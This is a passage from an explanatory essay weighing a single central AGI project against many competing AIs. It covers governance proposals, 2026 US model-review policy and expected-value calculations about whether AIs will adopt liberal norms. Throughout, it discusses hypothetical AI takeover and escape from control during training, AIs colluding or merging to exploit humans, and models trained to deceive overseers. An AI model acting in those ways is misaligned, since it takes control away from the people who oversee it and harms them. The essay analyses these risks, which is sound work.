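Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as any other, so an AI that gave itself intense joy would add as much to total happiness as an altruist who created another AI to feel that joy. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings who don't care to create more beings will be few, and so will use the universe's resources very inefficiently. He also suspects that current training gives AIs preferences about outcomes in the world and little interest in their own experiences.

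Shah put a related objection into numbers. Suppose there are a million sets of values that someone with human moral concepts could hold, and one of them is yours. Humans hold a thousand of these, including yours, so an AI aligned with humanity gives yours a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI holds some random number of them, S. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and if it is, its weight is one in S:

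(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

The expected weight is one in a million regardless of S, so replacing human values with a fresh draw means a 1,000-fold loss.

Barnett asked whether each new generation of humans isn't also a redraw. Shah said he worries about that less, because he shares far more background with future humans than with AIs. He also said he had built the model only to explain why anyone with values should dislike a redraw. It can't be used to estimate how common utilitarian values are among possible minds, which was the real disagreement. Barnett thinks humans set a low standard for utilitarian values. Shah thought that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why any humans are utilitarians, and that AIs may differ in all three. Barnett doubts that a mind must share others' emotions to be utilitarian.

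Greenblatt's objection weakens premise 6 the most. Barnett's main evidence is that AIs will probably be conscious and will know human moral concepts. But if most value comes from deliberate effort, people also need to know what AIs would do with spare resources, and there is very little evidence about that. Greenblatt added that if he shared Barnett's view of the facts, he would campaign for humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed AI successor. Even that position would be a reason to work carefully on what AIs want.

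### Racing, theft and reckless developers

A developer that stops to test a model loses ground to rivals that keep going. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that this would matter most between the first AI that matches humans and the first that far exceeds them. Safety research would be especially useful then because researchers could study systems similar to the dangerous ones, but a close race would make it hard for any developer to take the time.

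Having several AI developers may also make theft easier. Training an AI produces a large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent. With five developers, a thief needs to breach only one of five security systems. The RAND Corporation has found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Competition might also cause value erosion, the gradual loss of what agents care about as those who sacrifice it gain an advantage.

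Another argument for central control is that some developers may ignore the danger. A commenter on Forethought's essay used Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a few balls destroy whoever draws them. In the commenter's version, each attempt to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) is another draw, and the share of bad balls depends on how good alignment research is by then. Another objection to the essay was that a central project would probably slow AI progress massively, and that this was the most important consideration.

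Many supporters of a national project want it to speed up AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A central project could speed up development or slow it down, so concern about racing is a reason to support one only if its leaders are willing to slow down.

### What a single project would do

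*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could run such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. The government might not have to buy any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could use these powers to claim most of the advanced computing hardware, leaving nobody else with enough to train a leading model. Whether this would work is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

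The project's first priority would be to find out how hard it is to align systems smarter than humans. Technical teams would report to the leadership on a regular schedule, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities or effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Companies already use such factors to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's safety framework requires new tests each time effective compute doubles, Anthropic's each time it grows fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grows sixfold.

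For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the proposal, either technical staff or leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Separate teams would audit the managers and estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

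A private company can also pause, but its domestic rivals would carry on. A national project could stop all leading development in the country, leaving only foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal therefore includes one team to track other countries' progress and another to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, perhaps with controls built into AI chips. The project would also need a plan for using its advantage, if it succeeds, without violence, while leaving its adversaries their sovereignty and not provoking an attack, which Hastings-Woodhouse concedes may be impossible.

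A national project would leave foreign rivals outside its control, but an international one might include them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments could build AGI together, though Forethought describes the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it. One contributor drafted a treaty in plain English and tentatively concluded that such a project is feasible and desirable.

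In an interview with Forethought, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a model for AGI based on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. Member countries would share in it under voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable. The interview also covers MacAskill's proposal for an "AGI Convention" and the possibility that the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. If that happened, the consortium's voting rules would be something like a constitution for the whole world, including countries that never joined.

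### The danger of one controller

Forethought accepts that a single Western project would reduce racing among Western companies, but thinks regulation could achieve some of that reduction. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and a single project would lack those incentives.

Centralization could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause. Speeding up early could therefore make it easier to go slowly later. But China might pool its own resources in response, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan. An American project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might also be hard to stop when stopping mattered.

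Forethought is similarly unsure about theft. A single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. It would probably keep out weaker thieves, which matters if AI makes mass-casualty weapons easier to build. But China would have more reason to attack it and might be able to overcome the stronger defenses.

Forethought's biggest worry about a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up with each other, which spreads the benefits. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and it would probably work very closely with the president. That would make a coup easier. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AIs could do some of that work. The project's leaders could also give its AIs secret loyalties, and fewer outside experts would be able to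 discover them.

A well-designed project could have checks, such as letting private companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Forethought objects that these checks would depend on policy, and that a project with enormous power might ignore them. The same objection applies to Hastings-Woodhouse's board. Congress could give the board the power to refuse a training run, but someone would have to enforce its refusal against the people who controlled the AIs.

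Concentrated power may also increase the risk of AI takeover, which central control is supposed to reduce. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone using AIs to seize a country would have to trust them, and couldn't easily use other humans to keep them under control at the same time. Misaligned AIs would then have a good opportunity to take power.

Forethought disagrees with people who favor planning a central project now because they think one is inevitable. Training costs may drive out most developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

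Forethought's best guess is that centralization would probably do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. It would reconsider if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation of racing proved hopeless, or if someone found a robust way to prevent a coup. Its view also depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance much higher, and who expects AIs to do nothing valuable with the universe, could accept all of Forethought's claims about coups and still prefer a single project if it lowered the chance of an AI takeover.

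### American policy in late 2026

AI development is multipolar in late 2026. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. During the year, however, the US government began to influence who could use the newest American models.

In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the company shares it with trusted partners. The original proposal was 90 days. Public release usually comes after the partners get access, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. The order explicitly bars mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points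 out that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from a statute.

Yet that same month, on June 12, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1.

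On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did this under pressure and objected to making it "the long-term default". In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was choosing which companies could use the latest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

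Critics call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes an involuntary system of preapproval. They are right about the practical effect in the two June cases, since neither company could release its model as it wished. But a normal licensing system has published rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and still hadn't published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

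The American system is well short of a centralized strategy, because several companies train rival models. It also does little about racing or theft. The review comes just before release, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a thief could steal a model while its developer is using it only internally, or that a model could escape human control during training. Forethought suggested that a central body might approve the training of much more capable AIs while leaving several projects in competition. The American system instead gives the executive branch influence over who may use a finished model, under rules the public can't read.

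## Whether the belief predicts the strategy: mixed positions and polls

If people's views on the convergence claim determined their choice of strategy, those who accept it would favor many competing AIs, and those who doubt it would favor a single controller. Some writers fit this pattern. The Foresight Institute expects small AI agents to cooperate and funds decentralized AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be kind by default. In 2004 he proposed that one extremely powerful AI carry out what humanity would want if people could see their own values more clearly, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts in *Being nicer than Clippy*.

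Other writers don't fit this pattern. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that AIs might cooperate by merging into one. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, as writing that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". That is a reason to spread power even if AIs are dangerous. Carlsmith also distrusts concentrated power, whether humans or AIs hold it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), think the most advanced AI may be a network of many agents, but would rely on rules that humans design.

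| | Many independent AIs or developers | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AIs to cooperate on their own | Foresight Institute; Barnett, who says little about the number of developers | Dai, who predicts a merger but doesn't recommend one |
| Doubts this, or doesn't rely on it | Carlsmith; Davidson; Tomašev and colleagues | Yudkowsky, if the AI's makers could reliably align it |

Dai doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because a person can predict a merger and still dread it. People who expect AIs to adopt liberal norms and also want a single project to build those AIs are harder to find, but that position is consistent for someone who worries mainly about terrorists.

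The table also has no column for people who want nobody to build the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky is now one of them, at least for AI built with current methods.

### Cooperation that ends in a merger

Dai started with the example of two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with managers who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a combination of their goals. If the new AI pursues exactly the goals they gave it, it won't have the managers' conflict of interest.

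Suppose an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staplers are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of what they own. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% from fighting. If they build a successor that spends half of everything on paperclips and half on staplers, each gets 50%. A treaty could set the same split, but each side would have to keep watching for a breach. The successor would have no reason to cheat, because it wants both products. The two AIs would still have to check that neither had tampered with the successor's design.

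Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which quotes Robin Hanson's case for sharing one law with robots. AIs that had merged would need no law among themselves, so they could rob humans without damaging anything they depended on. That would remove one of the main reasons to believe premise 3 (that AIs apply their norms to humans).

Dai also sees a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals probably can't merge with an AI that doesn't. The safer AI might then have to compete alone against a growing coalition.

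One commenter replied that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Today's AIs can't merge, and if they get better at it gradually, people should be able to see it happening. Another commenter answered that gradual progress could still end with a single agent.

AIs might not need to merge to be dangerous to humans. On one commenter's view, they could remain rivals and still agree to cut humans out, much as European powers fought each other constantly but divided Africa among themselves more or less peacefully. A weaker nation that expected the rules Europeans used with each other to protect it would have made a disastrous mistake.

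If Dai is right, a multipolar strategy might only delay a singleton. It could still affect the singleton's goals, because ten merging AIs would have to compromise among their goals, while an AI built by a central project might have only the goals the project's leaders chose.

### Fear of a human dictator

One AI could also become dominant because its rivals arrived too late. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, compares how quickly the first power-seeking AGI would gain power with how long a second would take to arrive. It suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity, even though the systems it discusses seek power.

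Davidson is worried about humans who seek power. He compares an AI that takes over the world with a single person who does, and not, as AI Frontiers points out, with democracy. He says that "humans suck" and that "today's AIs are really nice and ethical". Today's AIs are nice largely because developers train them to be, so someone could agree with Davidson and still doubt that AIs would develop liberal norms by dealing with one another.

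His comparison counts against a central project because such a project would give a small group its best chance of seizing power. (Davidson discussed AI-enabled coups in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization.) Someone who thinks a human dictator would be worse than an AI might oppose centralization even if it made an AI takeover somewhat less likely.

But if AIs are nicer than the people who would try to seize power, that could instead be a reason for developers to train them to refuse those people's orders. A central project could do that too, if its leaders were willing to give up that much control.

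The AIs people use today may also be a poor guide to an AI that takes over, because an AI that seized the world by force would already have shown that it wasn't very nice. Human dictators aren't typical humans either, so the relevant comparison is between how badly AIs and humans ruthless enough to win a struggle for power would rule.

The commenter Matrice Jacobine made a related argument in *Discussion Thread* (2025), where Effective Altruism Forum readers explained their votes in a debate. Jacobine thinks recent language models show that alignment is easy and that future agents will follow plain instructions by default. Jacobine therefore worries that governments or corporations will use obedient agents to lock humanity into a dystopia. If that's right, the agents' norms will depend mostly on who gives the instructions.

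### Tolerance without the prediction

Carlsmith wants humans to extend liberal tolerance to AIs, but he doesn't predict that AIs will return it, and he says he isn't claiming that "tons of agents will converge" on such an ethic. He also thinks people conflate two fears about AIs with unfamiliar goals. One is that AIs might kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that they might become powerful and spend the future's resources on things of no value.

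To separate these fears, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbors kindly and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Liberals would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors. Carlsmith then supposes that the sect is smarter and more productive than everyone else, and that within a few decades it will gain, by honest means, more power than all other groups combined. Everyone else is richer as a result and keeps a large, secure share of the world, but most of the future's resources will go to paperclips.

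Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder or theft. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the kind of force people may use against an invader. He can therefore favor both tolerance for peaceful AIs and strong defenses against violent ones, and his tolerance gives him no reason to worry less about extinction.

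The example also counts against premise 6 (that the AIs' lives would go about as well as human lives). The sect's civilization would be peaceful and lawful, but most of it would be paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. To prevent that, some agents with enough power would have to care about those things.

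Carlsmith is much more generous to AIs than Yudkowsky was in his proposal to base the future on the wishes of all living humans. Carlsmith thinks that if humans already shared the world with AIs that mattered morally, those AIs should probably have a say too. People might want to exclude the AIs because their values would make the future worse by human standards, but the same reasoning would exclude many humans.

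Carlsmith also sees practical benefits in liberal norms, which help parties of roughly equal power avoid wasteful conflict. He thinks humans and AIs may pass through a period when their power is comparable. A fair arrangement made then could give AIs a reason to work with humans, and it might spare humans from having to trust any one person or machine with enormous power. This argument depends on rough equality, as does Millidge's version of the convergence claim, but Carlsmith treats the period of equality as a chance that humans might have to take quickly.

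### Many agents under designed rules

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. To produce a financial report, one agent might divide up the work, and separate agents might then search for company filings, extract the figures, and write code to analyze them. The researchers expect costs to push AI in this direction, because businesses won't pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

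Tomašev and colleagues don't assume that such a network would behave well. Agents might collude, and when many agents contribute to a harm, it is hard to say which was responsible. A group might also act like a corporation, with aims that none of its members has. People might not notice when the network became generally intelligent, so they suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that form stable, heavily used connections.

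Their plan has four layers of protection: market rules, safety training for individual agents, monitoring and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and humans would check their code, payments and messages before these had real-world effects. The layers back each other up well only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

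Tomašev and colleagues put a lot of hope in markets, as do Barnett and the Foresight Institute, but they would supervise the traders more closely. Whoever ran the approved channels in their plan would have great power over every agent in the market, even if hundreds of companies had built those agents. The plan's enforcement could therefore be quite centralized even though its agents are multipolar.

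The researchers also note that agents copied from one model may have fewer conflicts with each other. That would help them work together, but presumably also help them collude. Human supervisors would then need to watch for too much cooperation among AIs, whereas people who hold the convergence claim tend to see such cooperation as a benefit.

### The Existential Choices vote

From March 17 to 23, 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on how much priority to give to preventing extinction. *Existential Choices Debate Week* gathers the posts. Readers placed an avatar along a line to show how far they agreed that the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

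A footnote defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AIs killed every human but went on to live good, conscious lives, that would count as survival. MacAskill warned that this would confuse people, because most AI safety work would then count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. He expected that few people who understood the statement would agree with it.

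The definition put people with opposite views of AI on the same side. Barnett, who wants faster AI development, called the extinction of all intelligent life, including AIs, extremely unlikely, and later put the probability at around 1% this century. He had a reason to reject the statement because he thought it more useful to ensure "a positive transition to artificial life". Another voter said that the risk from AI deserved the most attention but rejected the statement, because under the footnote that risk was almost entirely about the value of the future.

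Greg Colbourn, by contrast, expected superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity soon unless people prevented its development. He counted this as extinction even under the footnote, because he thought the AI would have no moral worth. One voter ignored the footnote because they thought it went against common sense, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. It is therefore hard to tell from a vote whether the voter fears AI, and even harder to tell whether they expect AIs to cooperate.

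It may not reveal much about strategy either. A critic of the event argued that few projects predictably do more for one of the two goals than for the other. Work to prevent an AI takeover, for example, might both save lives and improve the future.

The Forum's polls have other limits as evidence of opinion. An early version was anonymous, but the organizers made votes public because they thought people would take them more seriously. With their names attached, some people may hesitate to say that they wouldn't much mind if AIs replaced humanity. In *DIY debate week*, the organizers also describe the polls more as a way to prompt people to take positions than as a tool for adding up preferences.

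Toby Tremlett, who runs the debates, advises people in *Propose a debate topic* (2026) to write a statement on which the Forum will probably be split. A nearly even vote may therefore also partly reflect how well he chose the statement.

According to the *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, more than 550 people voted in an earlier debate, in July 2024, about whether the welfare of AIs should be a priority. But they were readers of one website who chose to vote, so having more of them wouldn't make the result more representative of AI researchers, let alone the public.

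### Guesses about who accepts extinction

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals believe humans should accept extinction, the fate of almost every species, because AIs will be fitter for survival, AI Frontiers reports. He estimates that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AIs will be morally superior and the universe will be better with them in charge. If the groups don't overlap, they make up about 15% of AI professionals.

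Neither group needs the convergence claim. Someone who cares only about fitness could accept AIs that won by cheating and conquest. Moral superiority might include keeping agreements, but a single AI could be morally superior without having anyone to trade with. For instance, the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly, which would be a reason to hand control to one such AI or to many.

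The percentages are one researcher's guesses, and AI Frontiers doesn't explain how he arrived at them. The essay uses them to argue that utilitarians are a greater danger than people who celebrate fitness. It offers the 10% as evidence about AI leaders, though Critch was estimating the views of AI professionals in general. It also treats the 10% as utilitarians, but a person could think AIs are morally superior for other reasons, such as the AIs' honesty.

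People who would give AIs most of the universe may still oppose human extinction. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. An AI Frontiers article argues in response that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between AIs and humans would almost certainly choose the AIs. A survey would have to ask about both extinction and resources to identify people who accept the compromise. Asking only about resources would group them with people who don't care whether humans survive.

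### How a survey could measure the link

The Forum vote and Critch's estimates both leave out half of the comparison. To find out whether the belief predicts the strategy, a survey has to ask the same people about both. Separate totals aren't enough. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers expect AIs to adopt liberal norms, and 60 of the 100 favor a multipolar strategy:

| Possible result | Believers who favor a multipolar strategy | Doubters who favor it |
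|---|---|---|
| Belief strongly favors it | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Belief makes no difference | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| Belief counts against it | 20 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

The totals are the same in every row. Even a strong association wouldn't prove that the belief caused the preference. A general distrust of government, for example, might cause both.

During the Forum debate, Colbourn asked for something close to this, a short survey of voters' background assumptions, including the chance of extinction over periods from 5 to 100 years and the chance that AI successors would matter morally. A survey about the convergence claim would also need separate questions on whether AIs will keep agreements with one another and whether they will keep agreements with humans. It would also need to distinguish what people expect from what they want, because otherwise someone who shares Dai's expectation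 of a merger could look like a supporter of central control.

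## A worked calculation of how the belief changes the choice

A small model can show whether people who expect AIs to cooperate should favor a multipolar strategy, and how much the same belief lowers the value of preventing extinction. The numbers used here are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and readers can put in their own.

### What replacement by AIs would cost

Give a future that humans direct a value of 1, and a future in which AIs have replaced humans a value of v. If a project lowers the probability that AIs wipe out humanity by Δp, its expected gain is:

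Δp × (1 − v)

The project keeps its full value if the AI future is worth nothing (v = 0) and gains nothing in the long run if the AI future is as good as the human one (v = 1).

Let c be the probability of convergence, meaning that AIs adopt liberal norms with one another. Suppose their civilization is worth 0.9 if they do and 0.05 if they don't. Then:

v = 0.9c + 0.05(1 − c)

Someone who puts c at 0.8 gets a v of 0.73, so work against extinction by AI keeps 0.27 of its full value. Someone who puts c at 0.2 gets a v of 0.22, so the same work keeps 0.78 of its full value, about three times as much.

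That could easily settle a choice between two projects aimed at the long-run future, but it matters much less when comparing such projects with helping people now. On Bostrom's figures, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in ten trillion is worth ten billion lives. With c at 0.8 it would still be worth 2.7 billion, so a total utilitarian who accepted those figures would have little reason to switch to, say, malaria nets.

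The 0.9 is also generous, because it requires lawful AIs to have lives and goals nearly as worthwhile as humans'. If a lawful AI civilization were worth only 0.5, a c of 0.8 would give a v of 0.41, and the work would keep 0.59 of its value.

Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett traded estimates of something close to v in the comments on Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). Greenblatt guessed that AIs that seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control, and he put the chance of such a seizure at about 25%. Barnett gave these figures, adding that he hadn't thought much about them:

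| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AIs | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AIs | 15% | 25% |

Barnett's 15% falls inside Greenblatt's range, and at that figure, work to prevent replacement would keep 85% of its value. Greenblatt wondered whether they had only "minor quantitative disagreements". But Barnett wasn't reasoning as a total utilitarian here. He cares about the people and communities that exist now, which is why he halves the value of even aligned AIs if they arrive in a century. He was also rating unaligned AIs in general, most of which he doesn't expect to kill everyone.

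The figures explain his dislike of delay better than they explain any indifference to alignment. Waiting a century for AIs certain to be aligned would be worth 50%. Building AIs tomorrow would be worth more if they had more than a 41% chance of being aligned.

### What extinction would reveal about the AIs

The calculation so far uses the same c whether or not AIs kill anyone. That is a mistake if liberal norms would protect humans too (premise 3), because AIs that had killed everyone would probably not be law-abiding.

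Suppose AIs would have a 5% chance of wiping out humanity if they converged on liberal norms and a 20% chance if they didn't. Someone who starts with c at 0.8 should put the total risk at 8%, with 4 percentage points coming from each case. If extinction happened, the probability that the AIs had converged would therefore be 0.5. That gives a v of about 0.48, so preventing extinction keeps about 0.52 of its full value, nearly twice the earlier figure.

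Greenblatt made a similar point about takeovers, which he considered strong evidence that humans had failed to create desirable AIs. Barnett didn't consider them strong evidence. The correction would disappear if AIs were fair to each other but this didn't make them less dangerous to humans.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines expected loss as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and notes that this formula doesn't supply an agreed value for humanity's future. A belief in convergence can lower both terms. With the same illustrative risks, someone with c at 0.2 would expect a 17% chance of extinction and a loss of 0.90 if it happened, giving an expected loss of 0.153. For someone with c at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.042. The first figure is still three to four times the second, but slightly more than half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale)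 now comes from the lower estimated probability of extinction.

### Pandemics, lone AIs and people now alive

A pandemic that killed everyone before advanced AI existed would leave no AIs to build a civilization, so the term v drops out and preventing the pandemic keeps its full value whatever c is. The discount would apply only once AIs could keep power plants and chip factories running without humans.

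There might be other successors. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, argues that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would probably develop civilization eventually. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* estimates that alien civilizations would recover 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and would do about 90% as much good with them. They would therefore replace roughly 75% of the value, which makes preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases 75% less important. The 90% is a guess, and the 84% depends on a contested assumption in decision theory.

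Preventing a takeover by bad AIs doesn't lose importance in the same way, because such AIs could occupy space that aliens would have used better. If aliens would make up for 75% of the value lost without humanity and an AI civilization only 22%, AI takeover would be worse than leaving space to the aliens. The essay therefore presents a "Plan B" of making misaligned AIs less likely to spread through space as a serious option.

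The discount also doesn't apply to a single AI that defeats every rival. It would have nobody of comparable power to trade with, so the convergence claim gives no reason to expect liberal norms from it, and v stays at 0.05. If half the risk of extinction by AI came from a lone AI and half from a society of AIs, a c of 0.8 would leave the work with 0.61 of its value instead of 0.27.

The result also changes if the deaths of people now alive count separately. A strict total utilitarian adds eight billion deaths to the same sum as 10<sup>23</sup> future lives, so they barely affect the total. But someone might give half the weight to saving people now alive and half to the long-run future. The value that remains is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − v), which is about 0.64 with c at 0.8 and 0.89 with c at 0.2. The believer and the doubter now differ by a factor of only 1.4.

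Self-interest alone can justify a lot of spending. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Forethought points out, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that everyone in the country dies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible risk of extinction from AI, particularly if the planner was patient and AI-driven growth was fast.

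Even if they firmly believed in convergence, people who care mostly about the distant future would still accept more delay than people who care only about humans now alive. Greenblatt thought the first group should keep delaying AI until another year lowered the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. For the second group, assuming they see diminishing returns to wealth and very long life, his threshold was about 1 point. Raising v from 0.2, the middle of his range, to 0.73 would at most triple the longtermist figures, which would still be below 1 point.

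The model also assumes that humans who avoid replacement now stay in charge. If there were a 90% chance that similar AIs would replace them later anyway, the value of preventing replacement now would fall tenfold, from 0.27 to 0.027. This effect is about as large as that of moving c all the way from 0 to 1, so Barnett's claim that humans will lose control eventually could matter more than his optimism about AIs. The value of 1 could also be too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a future with humanity in it might be worse than one without, though they conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

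### One controller or many

The choice of strategy needs a different calculation, because central control and a multipolar world can each go wrong in their own way.

Suppose a central project avoids an AI takeover with probability 0.9, and a takeover is worth 0.05. If the project succeeds, there is a 0.5 chance that whoever controls it is good, which gives a future worth 1, and a 0.5 chance of a bad controller, which gives a future worth 0.1. The expected value of central control is:

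0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.50

Suppose a multipolar world avoids catastrophe with probability 0.8, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the world avoids one, it is worth 0.9 with convergence and 0.1 without. Its expected value is:

0.8 × (0.9c + 0.1 × (1 − c)) = 0.08 + 0.64c

The two strategies are equally good when c is about 0.66. With c at 0.8, the multipolar world is worth 0.59, which is better than the centralized one. With c at 0.2, it is worth 0.21, which is much worse. The belief therefore changes which strategy is better, whereas in the calculation about extinction it only made the same work less valuable.

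But other numbers can change the decision too. If the chance of a good controller falls from 0.5 to 0.3, central control is worth only 0.34, and a multipolar world is the better choice whenever c is above about 0.40. Two people who both put c at 0.5 would choose different strategies if one put the chance of a good controller at 0.5 and the other put it at 0.3. The table changes one number at a time.

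| | Original value | New value | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a central project avoids AI takeover | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Chance of a good controller | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Worth of a future under a bad controller | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Worth of a future after AI takeover | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a multipolar world avoids catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Worth of a multipolar world with convergence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
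| Worth of a multipolar world without convergence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.54 |

For some values of the other inputs, c does not change the choice. Even if convergence is certain, central control is the better choice when the chance of a good controller is above about 0.77, or when a multipolar world has less than about a 0.56 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

General pessimism about AI has little effect on the break-even. Halving both the chance that a central project avoids takeover and the chance that a multipolar world avoids catastrophe moves it only from 0.66 to 0.73. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. To tell which strategy his view favors, we would need to know how much worse he thinks the odds are under one than under the other.

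In this calculation, c must be the probability of convergence under a multipolar strategy, so any doubts about premise 2 should already lower it. The model also leaves out any benefit from convergence under central control, so it may undervalue central control.

### What would change each number

Most of these numbers stand for factual questions, and each has some observation that should move it. (The worth of a future is partly a moral question, but what would happen in that future is not.)

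- *Will AIs adopt liberal norms with one another?* This is c. It should rise if agents from different developers, with conflicting goals, keep their agreements over long periods even when cheating is profitable and hard to detect. Good behavior among copies of one model, or under close supervision, should raise it much less.
- *How good would the lives and goals of lawful AIs be?* The 0.9 in the first calculation depends on this. Evidence that AIs are conscious would support it, and so would AIs that used resources they were free to spend as they liked to make other minds better off.
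- *What would AIs want if the norms failed, or if one AI took over?* Greenblatt worries about AIs that training has selected for tricking their overseers and ruthlessly pursuing reward. Researchers could train small models that way on purpose. If the models still cared about others, 0.05 would be too low.
- *Can a central project avoid AI takeover?* One test is whether its staff can catch models that colleagues have secretly trained to deceive them. Another is whether its leaders stop a training run when a model fails.
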